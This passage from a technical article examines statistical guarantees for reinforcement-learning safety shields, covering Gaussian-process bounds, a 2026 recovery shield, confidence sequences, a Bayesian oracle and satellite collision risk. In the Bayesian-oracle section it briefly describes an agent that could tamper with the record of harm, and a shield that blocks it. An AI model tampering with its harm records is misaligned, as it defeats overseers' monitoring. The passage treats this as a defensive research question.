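The third row looks cheap because *B* is small. With *B* = 10, the multiplier is 15.3.

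Srinivas and colleagues point out that neither theorem covers the other's case, so the larger β is not necessarily safe under both assumptions. The kernel splits a function into components, from smooth to rough, whose prior variances *vᵢ* shrink towards zero. If component *i* has size *aᵢ*, the squared norm is the sum of all the *aᵢ*²/*vᵢ*. In a draw from the prior, each term averages 1 and there are infinitely many terms, so the norm is infinite. A function that satisfies the Bayesian assumption therefore violates the frequentist one for every *B*.

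### Setting β by hand

Nobody can determine *B* from the data. When no bound is known, Srinivas and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and doubling it. A guess that is too low loses a search algorithm some reward, but a shield using it would permit unsafe actions until someone noticed.

Many engineers choose β by trial and error. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, write that the rigorous bounds are too conservative to be useful, so practitioners often replace them with heuristics and lose all theoretical guarantees. The teams that proved the bounds also adjusted them. Srinivas and colleagues found that their algorithm worked better with β² divided by five. In that experiment, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 rounds, this lowered the multiplier from a range of 4.4–6.9 to 2.0–3.1. Chowdhury and Gopalan set the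 information gain to 1 in a test on temperature sensors because that value did better in cross-validation.

Fiedler and colleagues propose much less conservative bounds that can be computed explicitly. They also show that, for certain errors in the assumed model, the guarantee weakens gradually instead of failing outright.

Some of the slack is visible in Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof. It first bounds the noise using the kernel matrix of the actual measurements, and only then replaces that matrix with the worst case γ. If no two inputs are identical, a shield can stop at the earlier step and use

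$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{\ln\det(I+K) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

If all 99 measurements in the example were at almost the same speed, this would be 5.3 instead of 7.3. The engineer still has to supply *B*.

### The recovery-based shield of 2026

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference in May, describes a shield of this type. Its dynamics model is a separate Gaussian process for each state variable, with a zero prior mean and a squared exponential kernel. Each process uses the current state and action to predict how much its variable will change in one step. The software fits the kernel's variance and length scales to the data, although both theorems above treat the kernel as known.

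The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region that the system never leaves under that controller. When the agent proposes an action, the shield predicts the state after that action and after each of the next *N* steps under the backup controller. Each prediction is a Gaussian distribution, and the shield draws an ellipsoid around it. The shield permits the action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one lies inside the designer's region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

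Suppose that, at each step *t*, recovery fails with probability at most ε*ₜ*. By the union bound,

$$\Pr(\text{no violation in the episode}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_t \varepsilon_t.$$

The sum serves as θ for a whole episode. With ε*ₜ* = 0.0001, the lower bound is 0.98 for 200 steps and 0.90 for 1,000. These match the published bounds for eight of the ten test tasks. The paper lists ε*ₜ* as 0.00001 next to those bounds, but that value would give 0.998 and 0.99.

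The proof that a permitted action is recoverable assumes that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated with probability at least 1 − δ. In the appendix, Goodall and Belardinelli justify this mainly by assuming that the function has bounded norm, and mention as an alternative that it could be drawn from the prior. As written, the lower bound on safety is therefore a frequentist guarantee that depends on the norm assumption.

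By default, the software uses a fixed multiplier of 3.82 instead of the β from that argument. This leaves a probability of just under 0.0001 in one tail of a Gaussian. The result is a credible bound for a single prediction, so the shield in the experiments relies on the prior being right.

Two further steps weaken the bound even if the prior is right. Each ellipsoid covers one predicted step, but a recovery succeeds only if every step is safe. Accounting for all the steps of a 20-step recovery would multiply ε*ₜ* by 20 and lower the guarantee for a 200-step episode from 0.98 to 0.60. The shield also adds up the model's errors as if they were independent from one step to the next, which amounts to the mistake of drawing a new model at every step. If an unknown constant push moves the robot by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 mm per step, its position after 20 steps has a standard deviation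 of 20 mm, while independent errors would give 4.5 mm. A backup controller that corrects deviations will reduce the effect but may not remove it.

The shield uses Gaussian formulas because sampling such small risks is slow. Checking a risk of 0.0001 with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 simulated recoveries per action. In a pole-balancing task with a 20-step recovery, the Gaussian check took 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for 5,000 samples. Goodall and Belardinelli tested whether the predicted states follow a Gaussian distribution. In one obstacle-avoidance task, the states failed the test at 13 of 21 time steps. With 5,000 samples, the test detects even small departures from a Gaussian, but a risk limit of 0.0001 depends on the far tail, where small departures matter most. The samples also came from the Gaussian process, so the test could not show whether the model predicted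 the real system correctly.

### Results in ten tasks

At the end of training, the shielded agent's measured safety probability, averaged over five training runs, was 1.000 in all ten tasks. The table shows five of the tasks. The two comparison methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, limit expected violations through training and have no shield or backup controller.

| Task | Proved safety | Return, shield | Return and safety, CPO | Return and safety, PPO-Lagrangian |
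|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while moving | 0.98 | 30.7 | 152.0, 98% | 171.0, 81% |
| Mountain car | 0.90 | 91.3 | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88% |
| Obstacle, second layout | 0.98 | 22.9 | 15.3, 94% | 34.2, 0% |
| Road with a speed limit | 0.99 | 23.0 | 22.9, 97% | 22.9, 0% |
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.90 | 1,000 | 1,005, 98% | 624, 0% |

Safety was expensive in the pole task, where the shielded agent earned a fifth of CPO's return, and nearly free on the road.

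Much of the success is due to the backup controller. In most tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli derived it from the true equations of motion, which the agent is assumed not to know. With the hopping robot, whose state has 11 variables, the safe region was so small that the shield overrode the agent at every step. The return of 1,000 is the reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. For this robot, even the safe region was an estimate, which they checked with 256 simulated runs for each candidate size. By the rule used for the ramp, 256 runs without a failure support an upper limit of 1.2 percent on the failure rate.

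Goodall and Belardinelli also report temporary violations early in training, which they attribute to imperfect calibration. A valid confidence band would probably have prevented most of them, because with little data it would have been very wide and the shield would have left control to the backup controller.

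## Methods that use a prior but promise frequentist coverage

Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound for Gaussian processes holds for a fixed function, even if the prior does not reflect anyone's beliefs. The prior affects the width of the band but not its validity. Other methods use the prior in the same way for simpler models. If an engineer bases the prior on records of earlier ramps and those records are misleading, the shield needs more trials, but its error probability stays within δ.

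### Comparing the posterior with the prior

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, start with any prior density π₀ that is positive everywhere and compute the posterior density πₙ after *n* observations. Their set keeps the values whose posterior density is more than δ times their prior density:

$$C_n = \{q : \pi_n(q) > \delta\,\pi_0(q)\}.$$

With δ at 5 percent, a slip rate leaves the set when the data make it at least 20 times less plausible than it was under the prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that these sets form a confidence sequence for any such prior.

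The proof uses the gambler who bets against a candidate slip rate. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\pi_0(q)}{\pi_n(q)} = \frac{\int_0^1 u^k(1-u)^{n-k}\,\pi_0(u)\,du}{q^k(1-q)^{n-k}}.$$

The right-hand side is the gambler's capital after spreading the initial stake according to the prior, so Ville's inequality applies as before.

With a uniform prior, the prior density is 1 everywhere, and the posterior density at a failure rate of 5 percent after *n* clean trials is (*n* + 1) × 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 0.05 after 158 trials. The uniform mixture requires the same number because the two methods give identical confidence sets.

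The result is not a 95 percent credible set. After 158 clean trials, the posterior probability that the slip rate exceeds 5 percent is only 0.03 percent, and the Bayesian quantile rule would have permitted the crossing after 58 clean trials. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes the same gap in online experiments that compare two versions of a product, where the credible interval sometimes excludes "no difference" while the confidence sequence still includes it.

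When an action has several possible next states, a Dirichlet density replaces the beta density. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) shows this for draws without replacement. A robust shield can use the resulting confidence sets as its ambiguity sets.

### Good and bad priors on the ramp

The table shows how many clean trials the ramp needs under different priors, with θ and δ at 5 percent.

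| Prior for the slip rate | Bayesian quantile rule | Prior-posterior ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 49), mean 2% | 10 | 77 |
| Uniform | 58 | 158 |
| Beta(2, 8), mean 20% | 84 | 180 |
| Beta(10, 10), mean 50% | 292 | 863 |

The prior that favours low risk halves the number of trials the ratio rule needs. Suppose this prior is wrong and the true slip rate on the ramp is 6 percent. There is then a 54 percent chance of ten clean trials in a row, so the Bayesian rule wrongly permits the crossing more than half the time. The ratio rule wrongly permits it at most 5 percent of the time, even if the engineer checks after every trial.

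The set also widens when the data contradict the prior. If 20 of 100 crossings end in a slip, the set runs from 9.3 to 34.8 percent with the uniform prior and from 6.4 to 41.4 percent with the low-risk prior. The Bayesian 95 percent upper limit with the low-risk prior is about 19 percent, below the observed rate of 20 percent.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas conclude from their own examples that a risky prior has "a relatively low statistical price", and they suggest a uniform prior when the engineer has no idea of the truth. On the ramp, the number of extra trials depends on how concentrated the wrong prior is. The uniform prior requires 158 trials. The prior with a mean of 20 percent requires 22 more than that, and the more concentrated one around 50 percent requires 705 more.

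Whatever the prior, the ratio rule needs at least 59 clean trials, the number a gambler needs when betting everything on no slips. Prior knowledge can therefore shorten testing but cannot replace it. A hierarchical prior has the same limit. The gambler can use results from other cells to bet better on a new one, but a cell with no trials keeps its full range of possible slip rates. A Bayesian shield, by contrast, could let the agent enter that cell based only on results from neighbouring cells.

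### When the posterior is only approximate

Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) show in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* that this method works with any prior and any family of models that contains the truth. They also allow the gambler's capital to be approximated, because computing it exactly requires averaging the likelihood over the prior, which is often too hard for a large model. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, gives a lower bound on this average. A shield that uses this bound underestimates the capital and excludes fewer models, so its sets stay valid. If the bound were one tenth of the true average on the ramp, the crossing would need 208 clean trials instead of 158.

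The gambler can even bet with an ensemble, as long as the ensemble predicts each observation before it arrives. Its members don't have to be draws from a posterior, because bad predictions only make the capital grow more slowly. But the shield still has to find the most dangerous model left in the set. For a large neural network, it would have to search a vast number of possible weights, and nobody can confirm that any of them reproduces the real environment exactly.

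Kirschner and colleagues improve Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound for Gaussian processes by up to a factor of two. Their basic set for linear models does not need the norm limit *B*, but a shield for a robot on the ramp could not just drop *B*, because without it the set restricts the sliding distance only at the speeds the robot has tried.

### Searching for the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to complete models of the world, which it calls theories. Each theory gives a probability for every sequence of observations and a probability of harm for every proposed action. The paper assumes that the set of theories is finite or countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It also assumes that the true theory τ* is in the set and has a positive prior probability. A uniform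 prior over all slip rates between 0 and 1 does not meet this last condition, because it gives each rate a probability of zero.

Their first theorem is for independent observations from a fixed distribution. If no two theories are identical, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1, so from some sample size *N* onwards it has the highest posterior. Let *p*(τ) be the posterior probability of a theory and *h*(τ) the probability of harm it gives for an action. The shield finds the theory τ̃ with the largest product *p*(τ)*h*(τ). Once the truth has the highest posterior,

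$$p(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; p(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; p(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*),$$

so *h*(τ̃) is at least the true probability of harm. The weakness is that *N* depends on the unknown truth and on the luck of the draws. The shield has no way to tell whether it has enough data for the bound to hold.

An exploring agent chooses its actions based on what it has seen, so its observations are not independent. The second group of theorems covers this case and needs no minimum sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below δ times its prior probability.

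This is the prior-posterior ratio again, applied to a list of theories instead of a continuous range. The true theory's prior probability divided by its posterior probability equals the capital of a gambler who bets against that theory using the average prediction of all the theories. The gambler gains nothing on average, even when observations depend on earlier ones, so Ville's inequality still gives the bound.

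To turn this into a shield, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept at every step. While it is kept, the highest probability of harm under any kept theory is an upper bound on the true probability of harm for every action.

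In the ramp example, the theories could be slip rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 percent, with equal prior probabilities. For δ = 5 percent, α must be just below 0.0005. The shield then needs 142 clean trials to discard every theory with a slip rate above 5 percent. With ten thousand equally spaced rates, it needs 157, almost the same number as the ratio rule needs with a uniform prior.

The shield needs many more trials when each theory describes a whole environment. If there are 400 ramps with 100 possible slip rates each, there are 100⁴⁰⁰ theories, and a uniform prior gives each one a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. In one of them, the first ramp slips 6 percent of the time and all the others 1 percent. The shield cannot discard this theory until every ramp has had about 35,600 clean trials. Separate confidence sequences that share the same δ need 286 trials per ramp. A prior that gives more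 weight to simple environments would reduce the number of trials if the true environment is simple.

Choosing α is also a problem because the shield needs a lower limit on the prior probability of the true theory, which is unknown. A uniform prior over a finite list provides one, but on an infinite list the prior probabilities must shrink towards zero, so no single α works for every theory that might be true. A shield could avoid this by keeping every theory whose posterior is at least δ times its prior. But on an infinite list it might then be too cautious, because it could keep elaborate theories that fit all the data and predict harm from every action. Bengio and colleagues list similar overcaution as an open problem for their own shield.

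If the true theory is not on the list, the posterior may never converge. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a list with only two theories, such as that heads comes up 60 percent of the time and that it comes up 40 percent of the time. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings infinitely often between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

They also consider an agent that could tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the record is accurate, both fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α the shield probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the shield can block the first attempt, before any data could distinguish the two theories.

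### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their shields on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten options, called arms, to earn rewards. Each arm has ten known features that are 0 or 1. An unknown list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to an arm's average reward, and the agent begins with a uniform prior over the 1,024 possible lists. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but a reward above a fixed threshold causes an explosion and ends it early. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous.

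Each shield ran for 10,000 episodes. With α close to 0, the shield from the second group of theorems blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and reward was low. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a shield that uses the posterior mean risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The shield from the first theorem was about as cautious as the shield from the second group with a low α, although the data were not independent, as the first theorem assumes they are.

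Each list in this task has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 5 percent requires α below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. In a separate test without a shield, the estimates were too high more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true risk of 50 percent, a large α usually gave estimates that were too low. Most of the estimates that were too high were for safer actions, where they matter less.

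Even a shield given the true list allowed many explosions when its risk limit was 10 percent per action. If all 25 actions in an episode carried that risk, 93 percent of episodes would end in an explosion.

### The least favourable prior that fits the facts

**Conservative Bayesian inference** comes from software reliability, where engineers must judge systems such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown after tests with few or no failures. With so few failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that choosing a complete prior for convenience adds unjustified assumptions. They ask the engineer only for a few facts that the evidence supports, then report the least favourable result across all priors that agree with those facts.

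Suppose design checks make the engineer 80 percent confident that the ramp's slip rate is at most 1 percent, and the engineer claims nothing else. The shield permits the crossing once the posterior probability that the rate is at most 5 percent reaches 95 percent. The least favourable prior puts 80 percent on a rate of exactly 1 percent, the acceptable value that clean trials support least. It puts the other 20 percent just above 5 percent, the unacceptable value that they support most. After *n* clean trials, the posterior probability that the ramp is acceptable is

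$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.99^n}{0.8 \times 0.99^n + 0.2 \times 0.95^n},$$

which reaches 95 percent after 38 trials. If the engineer is only 50 percent confident at the start, it takes 72.

This method's guarantee holds however the engineer might have filled in the rest of the prior, but it does not ensure coverage for every true slip rate. If the ramp slips 6 percent of the time, the chance of 38 clean trials is still 9.5 percent, nearly twice δ. The guarantee also depends on the engineer's initial 80 percent being accurate.

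In this example, the argument fails after a single slip, because the engineer's claim allows all of the 80 percent prior probability to be on a slip rate of exactly zero, which one slip rules out. The least favourable posterior probability of an acceptable ramp is then zero, however many clean trials follow. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding a lower limit on the failure rate, based for example on the known frequency of hardware faults. If the engineer can show that the slip rate is at least 0.1 percent, a record with one slip passes after 110 trials.

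The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Suppose that after the 38 clean trials, the engineer wants the probability of a slip on the next crossing. The least favourable prior now puts the 20 percent at a slip rate of 3.75 percent instead of just above 5 percent, because a lower rate is more compatible with the clean record. The risk is then 1.22 percent, compared with 1.20 percent under the prior from the first question. The difference is small here, but a prior that is conservative for one question can give an overly optimistic answer to another.

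Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for predicting future failures and use it to measure how much a complete prior contributes. In one of their examples, software must have a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 tasks without failure. With a uniform prior, showing this takes 4,602 failure-free tests. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates and use the least favourable prior with those probabilities. The number of tests needed rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they divide the ranges. Most of the apparent reduction in testing therefore came from the shape of the uniform prior within each range, which the engineer may have had no reason to choose.

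The calculations are quick for one unknown failure rate, but a shield has to combine many such rates. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) uses partial prior knowledge to compute intervals for the parameters of a Markov model, then verifies a robot's behaviour on the resulting interval model while the robot operates. A shield could be built on such intervals, but its guarantee would still depend on the prior knowledge the engineer supplied.

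## What each guarantee says about the one true environment

With θ and δ at 5 percent, the Bayesian quantile rule with a uniform prior permits the wet ramp after 58 clean trials, and the frequentist test permits it after 59. Both results come from 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. In the Bayesian rule, this is the posterior probability that the ramp's failure rate exceeds 5 percent, while in the frequentist test it is the probability of 59 clean trials if the failure rate is 5 percent. This difference matters when estimating how many of the permitted actions are dangerous.

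### One number, two meanings

For the frequentist, 0.95⁵⁹ is the probability that a ramp with a slip rate of exactly 5 percent produces 59 clean trials in a row:

$$\Pr(\text{59 clean trials} \mid q = 0.05) = 0.95^{59}.$$

For the Bayesian, the posterior density after 58 clean trials is $59(1-q)^{58}$, so

$$\Pr(q > 0.05 \mid \text{58 clean trials}) = \int_{0.05}^{1} 59(1-q)^{58}\,dq = 0.95^{59}.$$

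The imaginary clean trial in the uniform prior makes up for the missing 59th.

Only the second calculation depends on how common each kind of ramp was to begin with. Using a uniform prior means assuming that all kinds were equally common, which may be wrong.

### When most actions are dangerous

Suppose an environment has 400 risky actions. Of these, 360 slip 6 percent of the time and 40 slip 1 percent of the time, but the engineer doesn't know this. An action that slips 6 percent of the time has a 2.8 percent chance of getting through 58 trials without a slip, and one that slips 1 percent of the time has a 56 percent chance. The Bayesian shield with a uniform prior therefore permits, on average, about 10 of the dangerous actions and 22 of the safe ones. About 31 percent of the permitted actions are too risky, although the shield assigned each of them only a 4.8 percent probability of being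 too risky.

The shield calculated the posterior correctly, but from a prior that doesn't match the true environment. Under that prior, the average slip rate is 50 percent, rates near 6 percent are no more common than any others, and 4.8 percent of the actions with 58 clean trials would be too risky. That figure can also be too high. If only 40 of the 400 actions were dangerous and 360 were safe, 0.5 percent of the permitted actions would be dangerous.

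The frequentist test does no better in the original environment. After 59 trials per action, about 30 percent of the actions it permits are too risky. This doesn't violate its guarantee, because only 2.6 percent of the dangerous actions pass, and the guarantee allows 5 percent. If *b* is the share of all actions that are dangerous, *w* the chance that a dangerous action passes and *r* the chance that a safe one does, the dangerous share of the permitted actions is roughly

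$$\frac{b\,w}{b\,w + (1-b)\,r}.$$

Coverage limits only *w*. When dangerous actions outnumber safe ones nine to one, even a small *w* lets through a sizeable group.

| Rule | Clean trials per action | Dangerous actions permitted, of 360 | Safe actions permitted, of 40 | Dangerous share of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 58 | 9.9 | 22.3 | 31% |
| Frequentist, each action tested alone | 59 | 9.4 | 22.1 | 30% |
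| Bayesian, prior that matches the population | 100 | 0.7 | 14.6 | 4.8% |
| Frequentist, one bound for all 400 actions | 176 | 0.007 | 6.8 | 0.1% |

The last two rows show two ways to fix the problem. Dividing δ over all 400 actions requires 176 clean trials per action and gives a much stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 95 percent, the shield permits no dangerous action, whatever the mix of actions. The 0.1 percent figure is specific to this environment. If all 400 actions were dangerous, any action that passed would be dangerous, but in at least 95 percent of repetitions none would pass.

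The Bayesian repair is a better prior. If the engineer knows the mix from earlier environments, the odds that an action is dangerous after *n* clean trials are 9 × (0.94/0.99)ⁿ. These odds fall below 1 to 19, a probability of 5 percent, after 100 trials. Of the actions then permitted, 4.8 percent are dangerous, matching the posterior. With a hierarchical prior, the engineer could learn much of the mix from the trials themselves. The 400 actions slip 5.5 percent of the time on average, so a few trials of each would show that a prior mean of 50 percent is far too high.

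Even with a correct prior, the Bayesian guarantee is weaker than the bound that covers all 400 actions. It allows one permitted action in twenty to be dangerous, and in this environment the shield has about a 52 percent chance of permitting at least one dangerous action. To make a statement about the whole environment, a Bayesian also has to calculate the joint probability that all the permitted actions are safe.

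### When more data bring agreement

The prior matters less as trials accumulate. According to the **Bernstein–von Mises theorem**, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the best-fitting value, and its spread matches how much that value varies across repeated datasets. A 95 percent credible interval then contains the true value in about 95 percent of those datasets. The theorem requires a correct model with a fixed number of unknowns, a true value away from the edge of the possible range, and a prior that doesn't rule out values near the true one.

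Agreement can take a long time. The beta prior with parameters 1 and 49, which favours low risk, has the following error rates on a ramp that slips 6 percent of the time:

| Trials | Datasets in which the 95 percent upper limit is below the true slip rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 54% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

This prior is equivalent to 50 imaginary trials with one slip. Its effect on the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and the width of the posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The excess over 5 percent depends on the ratio of the two, so it falls only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

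Rare accidents slow this down further, because the posterior doesn't resemble a normal distribution until there have been several accidents. The posterior never resembles one if the true value is at the edge of the range, as it is for an accident that can never happen. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) derives the limiting distributions that replace the normal in such cases, and they can depend on the prior's shape near the edge. After *n* clean trials, with *n* large, the 95 percent upper limit on the accident probability is about 3.0/*n* with a uniform prior, 4.7/*n* with a beta prior with parameters 2 and 8, and 1.9/*n* with the Jeffreys prior, a common default with both beta parameters equal to one half. All three upper limits go to zero as *n* grows, but the ratios between them stay the same.

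A slip rate comparable to 1/*n* or smaller has much the same effect. Suppose the engineer uses the Jeffreys prior and runs 1,000 trials on a ramp with a true slip rate of 0.2 percent. The chance of seeing no slips is 13.5 percent, and the upper limit is then 0.19 percent, which is below the true rate. After 100,000 trials, the same problem arises on a ramp with a slip rate of 0.002 percent. More data fix the problem for any one ramp, but at every sample size the credible limit fails more often than δ on some other ramp.

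The theorem also doesn't help with actions that the shield blocks, because the agent collects no more data on them.

### Satellites that look safer when tracking gets worse

Bayesian and frequentist answers can differ by orders of magnitude in a problem from spaceflight. When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, operators estimate the distance between them from tracking data and decide whether to move one. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines the standard calculation, which treats the true relative position as normally distributed around the estimate. This distribution is the posterior for a flat prior, which treats every position as equally plausible before the data are seen.

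Let *R* be the combined radius of the satellites, *D* their estimated distance at closest approach, and *S* the standard deviation of the estimated position in each direction. The probability of a collision is the share of the posterior inside a disc of radius *R*. It is highest when the estimate indicates a direct hit, with *D* = 0, and even then it is only

$$1 - e^{-R^2/2S^2}.$$

If *S* is ten times *R*, the maximum is 0.5 percent, so the operator will be at least 99.5 percent confident that the satellites are safe, regardless of the tracking data. Worse tracking increases *S* and lowers the maximum further, an effect known as probability dilution. Balch and colleagues point out that ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are a few metres across and the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres.

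Setting a very low alarm threshold *t* doesn't reliably solve the problem. When *S* is much larger than *R*, the collision probability is about $(R^2/2S^2)\,e^{-D^2/2S^2}$. If the satellites are in fact heading for a direct hit, $D^2/2S^2$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance that the computed probability stays below *t* is about

$$\frac{2tS^2}{R^2}.$$

Balch and colleagues calculated how often a NASA team that treats a collision probability above 0.044 percent as high risk would miss a direct hit. The team would miss 8.8 percent of direct hits with *S* at ten times *R*, 35 percent at twenty times, and all of them beyond about 34 times. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 estimates for a direct hit with *S* at ten times *R*. The computed probability was below a threshold of one in 10,000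 in 2 percent of them.

Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a confidence region around each satellite's estimated position and moving a satellite if the regions overlap, allowing for the satellites' size. Worse tracking enlarges the regions, which makes the rule more cautious. Carpenter and colleagues note that, with a flat prior, the confidence ellipse for the relative position is identical to the credible ellipse. The standard method still differs from Balch and colleagues' rule, because it measures how much of the posterior lies on the collision disc rather than whether the disc touches the ellipse.

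### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that every posterior with a bounded density has this defect for some question. Choose any true value θ*, any small α and any probability *p* below 1. Then there is a set *A* that doesn't contain θ* and satisfies

$$\Pr_{\theta^*}\big(\text{posterior probability of } A \ge 1-\alpha\big) \ge p.$$

Some false statement will almost always receive a high posterior probability. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that, with probability at least *p*, the posterior assigns it a probability of at most α. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is false, but its posterior probability is then at least 1 − α.

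Suppose a ramp slips 6 percent of the time. The statement that its slip rate is not between 5.9 and 6.1 percent is then false, but with a uniform prior and 100 trials, the statement's posterior probability is above 96 percent no matter how many of the trials end in a slip.

*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) stresses that the theorem applies to any method whose degrees of belief add up to one, including non-Bayesian methods. In such a method, all belief must be divided between "collision" and "no collision". When the data are poor, little belief is assigned to "collision", so nearly all of it is assigned to "no collision", although the data support neither.

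Balch and colleagues conclude that the frequentists are right about such probabilities, and that the false confidence theorem undermines the reconciliation between the two schools based on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. That goes too far for a shield that has to answer one fixed question, because the region in the proof must shrink as data accumulate, while the shield's threshold θ stays fixed. No shield needs to know whether a slip rate is outside a tiny interval around its true value. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) also acknowledges that the original theorem proves only that statements prone to false confidence exist.

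Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, looked for cases where false confidence is a practical concern and found the most extreme ones where the quantity of interest is a non-linear function of several unknowns. In one example, the quantity is the ratio of two means, 0.1 and 0.01, so its true value is 10. With 100 measurements of each mean and a noise level of 1, the posterior probability that the ratio was between 6 and 14 was at most 5 percent in more than 80 percent of datasets. They warn against relying on large-sample theorems in such situations.

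Shields can face similar ratios. Suppose an agent waits in a state where each step has tiny probabilities *c* of a crash and *e* of a safe exit. Its probability of eventually crashing is *c*/(*c* + *e*). If neither event has happened in 10,000 steps, a uniform Dirichlet prior gives a posterior for this risk that is still uniform between 0 and 1. The agent has learned that both events are rare but not which is more likely, so the shield's decision depends entirely on the prior.

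### Replies from statisticians and from NASA

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the Bayesian calculation is misleading but propose a different remedy. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior, but its limits have the correct coverage. They derive one directly for the distance between the satellites instead of calculating the distance from a distribution over positions. In their example, the combined radius is 2 and the true distance is 1.99, so the satellites just collide. With an estimated distance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the posterior probability of a collision is just under 5 percent, while the confidence distribution gives 22 percent. In their simulations, the confidence distribution wrongly gave more than 95 percent confidence in a miss for only about 5 percent of datasets, while the Bayesian posterior did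 so more often as the noise increased.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that this remedy works only for one-sided statements, such as that the distance is at most 2. When the true distance is 2, the false statement that it is below 1.5 or above 2.5 still tends to receive high confidence. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) objects that the theorem doesn't apply to this confidence distribution, which puts positive probability on a single value and so has no bounded density. But the simulated example doesn't depend on the theorem.

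Whether a risk exceeds θ is a one-sided question, so this exchange does not affect the frequentist limit for a single ramp. It matters more when a shield combines several ramps. If the shield draws each ramp's slip rate from a confidence distribution instead of a posterior, the resulting limit on the route's risk is not guaranteed to have the right coverage.

Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), who are NASA practitioners, raise a different objection in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. They accept that a low collision probability based on poor data does not prove safety, but still recommend using it, because manoeuvres interrupt missions and carry their own risks, and because about 95 percent of the debris that could destroy a satellite is too small to track anyway. They tested the alternatives on about 11,000 past encounters of twelve spacecraft.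 Two days before closest approach, the usual threshold would have triggered action in 48 cases, and a rule against any overlap with the 95 percent ellipse would have triggered it in 364.

Their objection is about costs, and it doesn't show that the computed probabilities are right. A Bayesian can make a stronger case from base rates. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that, before any tracking data, a typical close encounter has about a one in a million chance of being a collision. A test that misses 1 percent of collisions would then miss a collision about once in every 100 million encounters. (They give about one in ten thousand, apparently because they divided the two figures instead of multiplying them.) The miss rates that Balch and colleagues calculated apply only to satellites that are going to collide. An operator who sees a low probability wants to know how often such encounters end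 in a collision, and almost none do. The same two questions arise for the 400 actions, but most of those cases are dangerous.

This defence requires the prior to match the real traffic. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) grants that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. But nobody chose the flat prior because it matched the traffic. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, warn that adding up the computed probabilities may not give the long-term frequency of collisions, because the calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption. Carpenter and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past encounters instead. Their first attempt gave surprisingly small miss distances, averaging about 5 km, which they suspect may be due to numerical problems.

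### A post in the robot's path

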